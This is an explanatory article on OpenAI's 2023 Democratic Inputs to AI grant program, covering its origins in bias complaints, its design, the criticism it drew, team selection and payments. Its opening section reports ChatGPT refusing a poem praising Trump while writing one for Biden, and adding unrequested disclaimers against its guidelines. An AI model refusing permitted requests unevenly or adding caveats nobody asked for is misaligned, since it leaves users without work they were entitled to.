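# OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant program: origins, design and selection

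## Why did OpenAI say the public should help decide how its AI behaves?

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched the Democratic Inputs to AI grant program on 25 May 2023. In the call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company's controlling nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI had first argued for the idea on 16 February 2023, in a post that answered complaints about ChatGPT's political bias.

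### The complaints

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February users were posting answers they took as proof of a liberal slant. USA Today reported in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes", on the grounds that it did not produce partisan content, but had written one praising Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, called the matter "a serious concern". Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that no AI software could be politically neutral, but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected" towards the left. Some conservatives suspected that OpenAI's employees were steering the answers.

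Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the company was working to make the default settings more neutral and to let users adjust the system to their preferences "within broad bounds". He did not say who would set the bounds. OpenAI took up that question in the February post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The company conceded that many of the complaints were valid. It also thought users misunderstood how it shaped ChatGPT's answers, so the post began by explaining the process.

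### How OpenAI shaped ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI built ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text that included parts of the internet. OpenAI gave the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A model trained on billions of sentences learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it also learns the biases in those sentences.

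Fine-tuning came next, to narrow the model's behaviour. Human reviewers used guidelines written by OpenAI to rate possible answers to sample requests, and the model generalised from their ratings to new requests. Because nobody could foresee every request, the guidelines covered categories of requests. Some instructions were specific, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, while others were looser, such as to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met with the reviewers weekly to answer their questions. The company thought the whole process was more like training a dog than ordinary programming.

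OpenAI acknowledged that bias can enter through the text, the reviewers or the guidelines. It called any political biases that came through "bugs, not features", since its guidelines forbade reviewers to favour any political group. But unlike the text and the reviewers, the guidelines consist of choices that somebody at OpenAI made and wrote down. Avoiding a position on controversial topics is a policy, and a person can reasonably ask who adopted it. For this reason, OpenAI's answer to complaints about bias included "who should decide?" in its title.

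OpenAI published part of the guidelines with the post, and Kopytoff (2023) described them for Fortune in *‘I can’t answer that’*. ChatGPT could argue for using more fossil fuels if a user asked, but if asked to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks, it was only to describe arguments that historical people and movements had made. The blogger Tim Boucher tried the fossil-fuel request a day after the post appeared. The guidelines called for the argument "without qualifiers", yet ChatGPT opened with a disclaimer and closed with a warning about pollution and climate change. Boucher also found it odd that the document was dated July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, though Kopytoff reported that OpenAI had updated it in December. One attempt is weak evidence of how often the model departed from its guidelines. But OpenAI admitted that fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent", and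 a rule written by the public would have to be taught to the model through the same unreliable process.

### Better defaults, customisation and public input

OpenAI proposed three "building blocks" for the future. The first was to improve default behaviour, how a model acts when a user has not customised it. ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered, answered some it should have refused, and made things up. The second was to let users define their AI's values within broad bounds, even where this led to answers that other people, including OpenAI's staff, would strongly disagree with. The third was public input on the defaults and on the "hard bounds", the limits that no user can change.

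OpenAI argued that because people's values differ, no default behaviour will suit everyone, so each user should be able to change it. Without limits, though, customisation would help people with malicious aims and produce "sycophantic AIs" that amplify whatever their users already believe. Somebody therefore has to set bounds. OpenAI said that if it tried to make all these decisions alone, it would fail its Charter, the company's statement of principles, which it quoted as a commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". One way to avoid such concentration was to give the people who use these systems, or are affected by them, some influence over the rules.

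OpenAI's argument relies mainly on its Charter, but the connection is looser than it looks. In the clause as Boucher quotes it, OpenAI promises not to enable any use of AI or AGI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The clause concerns how people use AI. In February OpenAI extended it to cover who writes the rules, and the words it put in quotation marks do not appear in the clause. The wider reading is natural, and it commits OpenAI to more than the original wording did. Still, a worry about concentrated power could equally lead to government regulation or open release of the models, and OpenAI claimed only that public input was "one way" to address it.

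In *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a talk for the OpenAI Forum, OpenAI policy researcher Lama Ahmad discussed with Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang why a chatbot should need public input when most software does not. Siddarth and Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in 2023 to develop new ways of making collective decisions about technology. Siddarth said that nobody wants a deliberative process over an upgrade to Google Sheets. Huang answered that a language model deals directly in language and opinion, and will produce a view on abortion if a user asks for one. Ahmad compared language models with social media news feeds, which also rested on choices about values, though those choices were hidden. She wondered what people would have said if asked about those feeds before 2006.

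Suppose a user who has changed no settings asks for a scathing poem about a serving senator. The assistant's default might be to write the poem, to refuse, or to summarise what the senator's critics and defenders think. The complaint about the Trump and Biden poems was that the response depended on the politician's party, and a better default would at least avoid that. But refusing all such poems is as even-handed as writing them all, so neutrality between the parties does not settle which the assistant should do.

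Now suppose that the user is a satirist who has set the assistant to be as partisan as she likes. It writes the poem without hedging, whatever OpenAI's staff think of it. She then asks for a version that urges readers to attack the senator at his home. If a hard bound forbids that, her settings cannot override it. Under OpenAI's plan, the public would help decide how the assistant behaves by default and how far users can customise it, rather than vote on the poem itself. When OpenAI launched the grants in May, its first example of a rule that no single company should dictate was the conditions under which AI should criticise public figures, so it evidently regarded that question as open.

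### What OpenAI promised, and what Boucher objected to

OpenAI made modest commitments in the February post. It promised its reviewers clearer instructions on bias and controversial figures. It was also working towards publishing aggregate demographic information about the reviewers and developing the upgrade that would let users customise ChatGPT. Most of the work it described on public input had already begun. It had brought in outsiders for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and had asked for public comment on AI in education. It was in the "early stages" of pilots to gather public input on how its systems should behave, ways of disclosing that content came from AI, such as watermarking, and its policies for releasing models. It was also exploring outside audits of its safety and policy work.

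The central sentence was much bolder, stating OpenAI's belief that "many decisions about our defaults and hard bounds should be made collectively". OpenAI did not say which decisions, who would make them or how, set no date, and did not commit to following the result. Boucher saw a similar gap in the phrase "limits defined by society", and asked which society OpenAI meant and how that society would define the limits. He also doubted that the tolerance for disagreeable answers would last, since technology companies tend to start out permissive and begin taking things down after enough bad publicity.

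Boucher's main objection was that OpenAI left out ownership when it wrote that it wanted access to AI, benefits from AI and influence over AI to be widespread. He described influence as a company inviting its users to vote for a feature on a website, and ownership as deciding what to build and how to build it, profiting from it, and being able to keep others from using it. If OpenAI had a duty to avoid concentrating power, he asked, didn't it breach that duty by keeping ownership to itself? He thought Stability AI had given a stronger sign of living up to such a principle by releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as open source.

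Two points in the post could support a reply. First, a footnote limits OpenAI's proposals to the behaviour of AI systems in the near term, so OpenAI never offered them as a full answer to the concentration of power. Second, the post refers to decisions "made collectively", which implies more public control than "influence". If a representative group of citizens decided where a hard bound lay, it would have a say in how the system gets built, which Boucher counts as part of ownership. But the group would have that say only if its decision bound the company, which OpenAI had not promised, and the post treats influencing the rules and making decisions collectively as though they were the same. The post has no answer on profit or the power to exclude. Altman came nearer to one in May, in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he said that a nonprofit controlled the business,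 capped investors' profits and had humanity as its principal beneficiary. That arrangement concerned who should benefit from OpenAI's work and gave the public no control over it.

### From February to May 2023

On 24 February, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it hoped "the institutions of the world" would eventually agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI, with individual users having a lot of discretion within them. In the shorter term, it planned to run "experiments for external input".

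One partner in those experiments was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). OpenAI mentioned pilots in its February posts but named no partner, so it is uncertain whether those pilots were joint ones. In the OpenAI Forum talk, posted in July, Huang said active work on CIP's pilots began near the beginning of the year, and Ahmad described collaborating with CIP "over the past few months". CIP called its method "alignment assemblies". In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, CIP argued that market incentives among a few firms could not set a public vision for the technology, and that ordinary people should help shape the models themselves.

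CIP ran its pilot with OpenAI for two weeks in June 2023, after the grant program had opened, to find out which risks from language models the American public most wanted companies to measure and reduce. CIP's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, describes the participants as a demographically representative group of 1,000 people. In the Forum talk, Siddarth gave two reasons for starting with evaluations, the tests that establish what a model can do and what harm it might cause. People cannot judge what principles a system should follow until they understand its capabilities, and a developer can combine tests from different groups without first getting them to agree.

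OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant that it would join a roundtable and consider and respond to the report's findings, but it did not agree to adopt them. Ahmad's reason for going slowly was that training a model directly on the public's answers could have unintended consequences for the many people who use it every day. She accepted that going slowly had a drawback, because people judge such a process partly by whether anything comes of it.

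In early May OpenAI also turned to Colin Megill, co-founder of Polis, a nonprofit platform for public deliberation, in which people weigh one another's views before settling on their own. *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024), by Billy Perrigo of TIME, describes Megill's meeting with seven OpenAI staff at the company's San Francisco office. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted his help. Megill believed that elections reduce each voter's many beliefs to one vote every few years, so the result often barely reflects what people want. He later advised the company. According to an abstract of Perrigo's article, OpenAI hoped to avoid the pitfalls that social media companies had met, which suggests that it wanted to protect itself as well as follow the principle in its Charter.

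Altman made the case to the U.S. Senate on 16 May. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he told Senator Cory Booker that the values and bounds of AI systems should be "set by society as a whole, by governments as a whole", and that the data for aligning them had to come "very broadly from society". He also spoke to Senator Alex Padilla about collecting "a representative set of values from around the world". In his written testimony, he cited the February post and announced an upcoming cybersecurity grant program, but did not mention one for democratic input.

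OpenAI used stronger language on 22 May, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide" how AI systems behave by default and within what bounds. It admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. On the same day its president, Greg Brockman, previewed an announcement at a San Francisco event. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI is exploring collective decisions on AI, like Wikipedia entries*, that he took Wikipedia as his model, since its editors have to agree on a text despite their different views.

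In early November 2023, in a conversation about how OpenAI should choose its rules, Altman told Perrigo and a colleague that "mass-scale direct democracy" was newly possible because "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". This differs considerably from Wikipedia or Polis, since people who each talk to a chatbot need never hear one another's reasons. Siddarth had been sceptical of direct democracy in the July Forum talk. She had learned from her earlier research on the collective control of data that people disliked the status quo but did not want to vote on everything.

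OpenAI opened the grant program three days after Brockman's remarks. Zaremba was the first author listed on the announcement, and the acknowledgments included Megill, Siddarth and Huang. The company now said explicitly that the experiments were not, "at least for now", meant to bind its decisions, a point the February post had left open.

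## What did the May 2023 call ask applicants to do?

OpenAI asked applicants to design a way for a group of people to decide how AI systems should behave, test it with at least 500 participants, and publish what they found. The company wrote that its "primary objective" was "to foster innovation in processes", and it cared less about the rules those processes produced. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, gave one reason in VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, saying the company wanted to see what people already working in the field would choose to focus on.

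### OpenAI's definition of a democratic process

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a "broadly representative group of people" exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides on an outcome by a transparent method. It attached a footnote to each part of the definition and left most of the design to the applicants.

The call gave examples of who should take part but no formula for choosing them. A question about a minority might need more members of that minority than a proportional sample would include, one about children might need educators and psychologists, and a local question might be left to the people of one area. A team could therefore choose a group that did not mirror the population if it had a reason. But psychologists would take part for their expertise, and OpenAI did not discuss whether their votes should count for more than a parent's. *Toward Democracy Levels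 for AI* (2024), a paper on collective decisions about AI, bases its definition on "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage of the decision. OpenAI's definition does not require this equality, so a process that openly gave experts two votes each could satisfy it.

OpenAI used "deliberation" to mean discussion that brings out people's opinions, helps them understand each other's views and lets them revise their own. It counted deliberation as successful if participants came closer to consensus, understood their differences better, or both. A discussion can therefore succeed even if two groups still disagree at the end, as long as they can explain each other's reasons. An opinion poll doesn't meet this standard because respondents never learn why others disagree.

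OpenAI mentioned four decision rules: electing representatives, majority voting, liquid democracy (in which people either vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust) and sortition (choosing participants by lot, as for a jury). Sortition only determines who decides, so the people chosen still need a rule for reaching a decision.

OpenAI listed nine sources of inspiration that work in very different ways. One was Wikipedia, which Brockman had already named as his model. On Twitter, Community Notes displays a correction under a post when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, which draw their members from the general population by lottery, and Platform Assemblies would bring such assemblies to technology companies. RadicalxChange is known for quadratic voting, which lets people cast extra votes on the issues they care about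 most, with each extra vote on an issue using more credits than the last. The others were MetaGov, which studies how online communities govern themselves; People Powered, which supports participatory democracy; Collective Response Systems, in which many people answer a question and rate each other's answers; and Polis.

Polis influenced the call more than the others did. Its users vote on short statements written by other users. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that several groups support. OpenAI illustrated the call with an invented conversation in which ChatGPT runs a similar process. A Japanese translation posted two days later, *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか* (2023), reproduces the English text.

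In the conversation, ChatGPT shows a participant the statement that users should not be able to personalise an assistant's views on controversial topics such as substance use. The participant disagrees. ChatGPT replies that 236,031 people also prefer individual choice, while 112,043 favour limits, and that the goal is a statement both groups can accept. The participant's first idea duplicates an earlier one. ChatGPT then suggests that people may agree more about protecting children. The participant proposes "different standards" for content for children, and 95% of participants agree.

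OpenAI meant to show how AI could summarise hundreds of thousands of opinions and help people who get stuck. But the participant never talks to anyone on the other side, and the winning idea comes from ChatGPT, a product of the company whose rules are under discussion. The result also leaves the original disagreement about adults and substance use unresolved. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) noted that almost all the winning projects were variations on Polis, and thought the "very directed" call probably explained this.

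### Money and dates

Any individual or organisation could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. Each recipient of the $100,000 would have to build a prototype, publish a report and release any code or other intellectual property under an open-source licence. With the minimum of 500 participants, the grant came to at most $200 per person, which had to cover recruitment, software, staff and analysis, as well as any payment to the participants.

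| Date in 2023 | Event | Time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | OpenAI opens the call | – |
| 24 June | Applications close | 30 days |
| 14 July | OpenAI notifies the winners | 20 days |
| 20 October | Public reports fall due | 98 days |

Some applicants had less than 30 days to apply. Harvard FAS's *OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) gave the university's researchers an internal deadline of 16 June, 22 days after the launch. OpenAI had only 20 days to review nearly 1,000 applications, or about 50 a day. The winners had 98 days to build a tool, recruit 500 people, run the process and write it up, which favoured teams that already had a working platform.

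### The eight policy questions

Applicants had to test their process on at least one policy question. OpenAI suggested eight and allowed teams to write their own, preferring questions that called for a nuanced policy rather than a yes-or-no answer.

Four of the eight questions were about what an assistant should do for its user: how far to let people personalise it, how to answer questions about the views of public figures, when to give medical, financial or legal advice, and when to offer emotional support. Two were about images: whether a model should identify a person's gender, race, emotion or name from a picture, and whom it should draw when a user asks only for "a CEO" or "a nurse". The remaining two were about how AI should handle human rights where local laws or cultures differ, and which categories of content developers should limit or refuse.

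OpenAI limited the program to model behaviour because it could then use A/B tests, which compare how one group of users responds to a modified product with how another responds to the existing one. For example, if participants recommended that an assistant answer questions about medicines but always name its sources, OpenAI could build that version and see how people used it. Such a test can show whether a rule works in practice, but not whether the right people chose it. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also decide on other matters, including AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed, but left them out of this program.

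Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* noted that the call included no questions on transparency, resource use or the copyright of training data, the topics on which OpenAI drew most criticism. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *There's a model for democratizing AI* that OpenAI wanted the public to settle awkward problems that it preferred not to take responsibility for and that did not directly affect its profits. The claim about profits goes too far, because a public decision that assistants should give no medical advice or emotional support would have restricted what OpenAI could sell. But Farrell is right that the scope excluded the question of who gains from AI. A team could not easily have added that question itself, because OpenAI had limited the grants to model behaviour.

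### The review factors

OpenAI listed eight factors for judging applications but published no weights, scoring scale or minimum standard for them. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a proposal on the question about medical, financial and legal advice.

| Factor | What OpenAI wanted | What a proposal on advice would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures of the method's quality, such as participant satisfaction, shifts in polarisation or scalability | Surveys before and after, to find out whether people changed their minds about AI advice and why |
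| Robustness | Protection against trolling and fake accounts | Identity checks, so that a profession with fees to protect cannot flood the vote |
| Inclusiveness and representativeness | People of different backgrounds and different familiarity with AI | Recruits who have never used a chatbot, alongside those who already ask one about their symptoms |
| Empowerment of minority opinions | A hearing for unpopular views, and influence for small groups on matters of great concern to them | Real influence for people who cannot afford a doctor or lawyer |
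| Effective moderation | Diverse viewpoints, a way to tell valuable comments from off-topic ones, and checks on moderators' biases | Moderators who can tell when a story about a misdiagnosis bears on the rule, and who do not defer to professionals |
| Scalability | Processes that can run online | Online sessions for 500 people that could later serve many more |
| Actionability | Results that someone can act on | A rule specific enough to train into a model |
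| Legibility | A process that is easy to understand and trust | A plain account of how participants' comments became the final rule |

A team could not maximise all eight. Suppose a team holds two-hour discussions in groups of five. With 500 participants, it needs 100 groups and 200 hours of moderation, which the grant could cover. With the 348,074 people in OpenAI's invented conversation, it would need about 139,000 hours. In her OpenAI Forum talk, Siddarth called the trade-off between scale and nuance a classic problem, and hoped that language models might ease it by moderating discussions and combining what people say. But an AI moderator could put off people who distrust AI, whom an inclusive process most needs to reach. OpenAI asked for virtual meetings, though it accepted that they might lose some benefits of meeting in person.

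In 1991, the political scientist James Fishkin described a related "trilemma", which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* summarises as a conflict between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equality of contribution. In the advice example, suppose 80% of the participants have a doctor and want the assistant to refuse medical questions, while the other 20% have no doctor and want answers. A majority vote would override the people with the most at stake. Giving them extra seats or a veto would protect them, but then the group would no longer mirror the population or its members would no longer have an equal say. One winning team had a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every session included a small group who thought it wrong to stop assistants answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes they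 strongly disliked.

People also agree more easily on vague rules than on usable ones. Almost everyone would accept that an assistant should "be careful with medical advice", but a developer couldn't use that rule to decide how the assistant should respond when a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with her blood pressure tablets. A rule that the assistant may explain known interactions but must not recommend a dose would settle more cases, but fewer people would vote for it.

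The call gave no weights for its selection factors, so applicants had to guess how OpenAI would trade one off against another. The best clue was its emphasis on scale. The call listed scalability both as a separate factor and as an example under the evaluation factor, and its only numerical requirement for a process was a minimum of 500 participants.

### What the application form asked

AI Policython, a team that included the Harvard student Lucas Chu, posted its answers to the application form as *Democratic Inputs for OpenAI*. OpenAI first asked applicants how long they had worked on democracy or consensus-building, which past projects made them proudest, what other commitments they had until 20 October, and whether any non-compete or intellectual property agreements overlapped with the project. It then asked which question they had chosen, why it suited public input, and what AI labs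 or developers "might change as a result". Applicants also had to describe their process, sampling plan, tools and biggest limitations, such as the chance that people would game the process. OpenAI offered to advise on finding a sample.

The team chose the question on human rights and local differences and added its own on what students want from AI. It planned a 60-hour event at which 300 people at Harvard and 500 online would write policy papers, to be reviewed by GPT-4, judges and a crowd. The plan met the minimum number of participants, but the other factors were harder to satisfy. Most of the first participants would be students at leading universities, who are far from broadly representative, and the team admitted that most would be knowledgeable about AI or highly interested in it. The online event was due in October, the same month as the report deadline. The posted text seems to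 have been edited later, since it refers to an AI Policython that had already taken place. It is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's questions than of the answers the team submitted.

### Did the call ask the wrong question?

In *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a writer for the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, argues that OpenAI was really asking "how can systems like ours improve democracy?" rather than how to develop its systems democratically. On this reading, OpenAI presumed that AI belongs in democratic processes and is here to stay.

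OpenAI's wording does not support the first claim. In the opening sentence, OpenAI offers money for "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow", and all eight questions concern those rules. Only later does it "also" encourage applicants to imagine AI improving democracy, and no review factor required a team to use AI. Perrigo distinguished AI's effect on democracy from the use of democratic methods to guide AI, and wrote that OpenAI had explored the latter. The Odyssean writer cites Moats and Ganguly for the call's hidden assumptions, but this one is not among the six they identify.

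The criticism still has some merit. OpenAI cared more about better processes than about the answers, and its only example used ChatGPT as the moderator. None of the eight questions was about whether a company should build or release a system at all. Moats and Ganguly also worry that consulting people on how AI should behave can make AI look inevitable, when a community might conclude that it doesn't need the technology.

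### Advice without power

The Odyssean writer's other claim, that participation was "purely advisory", is correct, and OpenAI said as much in the call. For the future, it hoped only for new tools that could "more directly inform decisions", which is still an advisory role. This fits poorly with OpenAI's own definition, in which the group must "ultimately decide on an outcome". Participants would decide only what to recommend, leaving OpenAI to decide what to do. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who said that without something at stake such exercises are merely "market research".

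OpenAI had good reason not to bind itself in 2023. Ten untested prototypes might have given incompatible answers to the same question, and the company could not have followed them all. The program also differed from market research because grantees had to publish reports and open-source their code, which let governments and rival companies use the methods too. But OpenAI could have made a weaker commitment, such as responding publicly to each recommendation with reasons for accepting or rejecting it. It had agreed to respond to the findings of its pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, but the call contained no similar promise to the grantees. In the OpenAI Forum talk, Siddarth said that people running such a process should know which decision they want to affect, but OpenAI gave applicants questions that were not tied to a pending decision.

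This matters for OpenAI's warning about participation washing, the practice of consulting the public for appearance's sake without giving it influence. OpenAI listed it among the dangers that applicants should "proactively address", along with poor representation, uninformed participants and manipulation by special interest groups. A team can recruit better or explain the issues more clearly, but only OpenAI can give participants influence over ChatGPT. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of participation that runs from manipulation to citizen control. *Participative stakeholder involvement follow AI systems entire lifecycle* explains that she called the middle rungs "tokenism", where people take part but gain no authority. By that standard the experiments were tokenistic, however well the teams ran them.

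Making the results binding would not satisfy Farrell. He thinks people often lack clear preferences about policy until unions, parties and other groups help them work out their interests and fight for them. His model for democratic control of AI is the strike by the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which won its members a share in the profits from AI. He also objects that OpenAI's version of democracy seeks consensus. This objection fits the invented conversation better than the definition, which allows for majority voting and for a better understanding of disagreement instead of consensus. His point about groups is harder to answer, because OpenAI mentioned organised interests mainly as a threat of manipulation, whereas he sees them as the way ordinary people gain power over companies.

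OpenAI described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation" and confined the new rules to "the bounds defined by the law". This addresses a worry raised in Democracy Technologies that OpenAI might rank its process above elected governments. The same writer also suspected that the grants could distract from the need to regulate quickly. OpenAI's statements do not resolve that concern, which depends on how the company behaved towards regulators. The writer pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. On the day the call opened, Altman said that the proposed Act could lead OpenAI to close its operations in the region, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers grants for democratic experiments in AI system rules* (2023).

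## Who chose the ten teams, and who was paid?

In the summer of 2023, a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications. OpenAI named three outside advisers when it opened applications, but it has not named the employees or explained how the committee reached its decisions. The payments are much better documented, because OpenAI, Inc. had to report its grants to the US tax authorities.

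### One application in a hundred

OpenAI briefly described the selection when it announced the program's results in January 2024. The applications came from 113 countries, and about 1 in 100 succeeded. OpenAI wrote that there were "far more than 10 qualified teams", and that the committee picked ten to "span a set of diverse backgrounds and approaches". The members of the ten teams came from 12 countries and had backgrounds in fields such as law, journalism, peace-building, machine learning and social science.

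A team could therefore do well on all eight review factors and still lose because another team had proposed something similar. OpenAI had said in the call that it wanted teams from across the world, but not that it would choose them partly for their differences. This was a sensible way to choose experiments, since OpenAI would have learned less from ten versions of one idea. How varied the ten were is open to dispute. Moats and Ganguly thought almost all of them were variations on Polis. At the program's Demo Day in September 2023, where the teams presented their work to OpenAI staff and outside researchers, one grantee sorted the projects into those that collected test cases, those that decided who takes part, and those that combined opinions into a result. Both descriptions can be true, because teams can work on different stages of a process that still resembles Polis.

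OpenAI did not say how many applicants were qualified, so a qualified team's odds of selection are unknown. With ten places, the odds would have been one in three if 30 teams qualified and one in 30 if 300 did.

The committee seems to have roughly met its 14 July deadline for a decision. Rappler, a Philippine news site that led one of the teams, reported that OpenAI selected it in July. OpenAI created its online repository for the program on 20 July, which also suggests it had its winners by about then. Even if the committee took until the end of July, it had to handle about 27 applications a day.

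An outside expert who spent ten minutes on every application would have needed about 167 hours, or more than eight hours a day for 20 days in a row. Employees most likely sorted the applications first and the experts saw only some of them, though OpenAI has not described any such stage.

OpenAI published no scores, shortlist or reasons for rejection. Nor did it publish a breakdown of applications by country or rules for committee members who knew an applicant. Many funders keep such details private, but OpenAI was asking applicants to design ways of making transparent decisions that the public could easily understand and trust. Its own selection did not meet that standard. A rejected team could not learn from OpenAI's public account whether its proposal was weak or merely too similar to a winner's.

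### The outside advisers

The call had a section headed "Application advisory committee". *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか*, the Japanese translation of the call, lists the three names in that section: Colin Megill of Polis; Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale; and Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre.

Later sources confirm that all three advised OpenAI. VentureBeat and IAI's speaker profile of Hélène Landemore describe her as an adviser to the grant program, and Perrigo reported that Megill was advising the company. In OpenAI's recording of Demo Day, the host introduces Ovadya as "one of our advisors".

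They were probably the "external experts in democratic governance" whom OpenAI mentioned in January, but OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI may have added other experts, and an advisory committee might have recommended teams without making the final decision. The January post thanked all three in a list of 23 people, without giving anyone's role.

Two of them had helped create methods that the call listed as inspirations. Megill had co-founded Polis, and Ovadya had written a paper on Collective Response Systems. Applicants could see both names while writing their proposals, and some may have guessed that something like Polis would be judged favorably, which could be another reason so many winners resembled it. But few people in 2023 knew enough about online deliberation to judge these proposals, and many who did had built their own tools.

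### Ties between advisers and winners

Ovadya had the closest tie to a winning team. The Demo Day team lists reproduced in *openai/democratic-inputs* name him as one of the four members of Collective Dialogues, which used online discussions to draft policies for AI assistants. OpenAI left him out of the final team list in its repository. He also co-wrote the team's paper, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), which states that he "advised on process design and implementation" but does not mention his place on the committee in its main text.

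Ovadya had worked with the team's leader, Andrew Konya, before the program existed. The paper cites a 2022 work by the two of them and two other researchers. The team also used "bridging-based ranking", a method Ovadya had helped develop, to find points of consensus.

One possible innocent explanation is that Ovadya started advising Collective Dialogues after the committee had chosen it, as part of the program's support for teams. OpenAI gave all the teams "hands-on support and guidance", and Ovadya said at Demo Day that he had introduced "process cards" to the program, standard descriptions that every team had to write of its method. But no source gives the date when he joined Collective Dialogues, or shows whether he reviewed its application or stood aside. OpenAI could have settled the matter by explaining how it handled conflicts of interest.

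Megill, an adviser, had a looser tie to a winning project, since he was not on its team. The Recursive Public team, a partnership between the London think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, gathered opinions on his platform, Polis, and one of the team's presenters thanked him at Demo Day.

Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, belonged to another winning team, Generative Social Choice. OpenAI thanked him in the May call, so he had probably had some contact with the program before applications opened. That contact may have given him early notice, but it does not show that he helped select the winners. He is not listed among the committee's three members, and OpenAI did not thank him in January.

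OpenAI answered a question about such conflicts in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the Form 990 that most US nonprofits must file every year. It answered "No" when asked whether it had given a grant to certain insiders, including "a grant selection committee member", or to their relatives or entities they control. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury in November 2024.

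If OpenAI counted its advisory committee as a selection committee, this rules out a grant to Ovadya himself. The question does not cover an unpaid adviser on a team whose grant went to someone else, so the answer could still be "No" if he had judged a proposal from people he worked with.

### The payments

In the return, OpenAI named the American organisations it had paid, but not the foreign organisations or any individuals. The table matches the payments to the teams. In the first six rows, the payee or the stated purpose identifies the team fairly clearly. The remaining matches are inferences from where the teams were based and how much each payee received.

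| Payee | Purpose stated by OpenAI | Amount | Team | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energize AI Inc | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $106,000 | Energize AI | Payee's name |
| Institute for Meaning Alignment | Democratic Fine-tuning Grant | $104,000 | Democratic Fine-Tuning | Stated purpose |
| University of Illinois Foundation | Inclusive.AI Gifts | $110,000 | Inclusive.AI | Stated purpose |
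| Harvard College | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $110,000 | Generative Social Choice | Members' university |
| University of Michigan | Democratic AI Processes Grant | $110,000 | Ubuntu-AI | Members' university |
| University of Washington | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $108,000 | Case Law for AI Policy | Members' university |
| Unnamed individual, US | Research Grants for AI Systems | $106,000 | Collective Dialogues | Inferred: the only team left |
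| Unnamed organisation, Europe | AI Research | $110,000 | Deliberation at Scale | Inferred: team based in the Netherlands |
| Unnamed organisation, Europe | AI Research | $72,000 | Recursive Public | Inferred: Chatham House |
| Unnamed individual, East Asia | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | $38,046 | Recursive Public | Inferred: Taiwanese members |
| Unnamed organisation, East Asia | AI Research | $104,000 | Rappler | Inferred: team based in the Philippines |
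| Unnamed organisation, East Asia | AI Research | $2,000 | Rappler | Inferred: a guess |
| **Total** | | **$1,080,046** | | |

The six identifiable American organisations received $648,000 and the foreign recipients $326,046. OpenAI described the foreign payments only as "AI Research", but they very probably belong to the program, because OpenAI mentions only grants for experiments in "setting up a democratic process" when it explains on the form how it monitors grants abroad. The two payments assigned to Recursive Public add up to $110,046, almost exactly what several other teams received. The recipient of the $2,000 payment is the least certain, since it could have been a partner of either East Asian team.

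The grant to an American individual is harder to attribute to the program, because its stated purpose does not mention democracy. The main argument for including it is that the other payments account for nine teams and leave only Collective Dialogues, most of whose members worked in the United States. OpenAI's nonprofit also itemised its 2023 grants, and the entries add up to exactly the $2,641,712 it reported, so the team could not have received an undisclosed grant from the nonprofit that year instead. Without the individual's $106,000, the program's total would fall to $974,046.

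Konya and colleagues spent $31,195 on recruitment for three runs of their process, which had 4,700 participant places in total, or less than $7 a place. If the match is right, that was less than a third of the team's grant. The call's minimum of 500 participants was therefore not very expensive to meet, at least for a team that recruited Americans online and already had the software.

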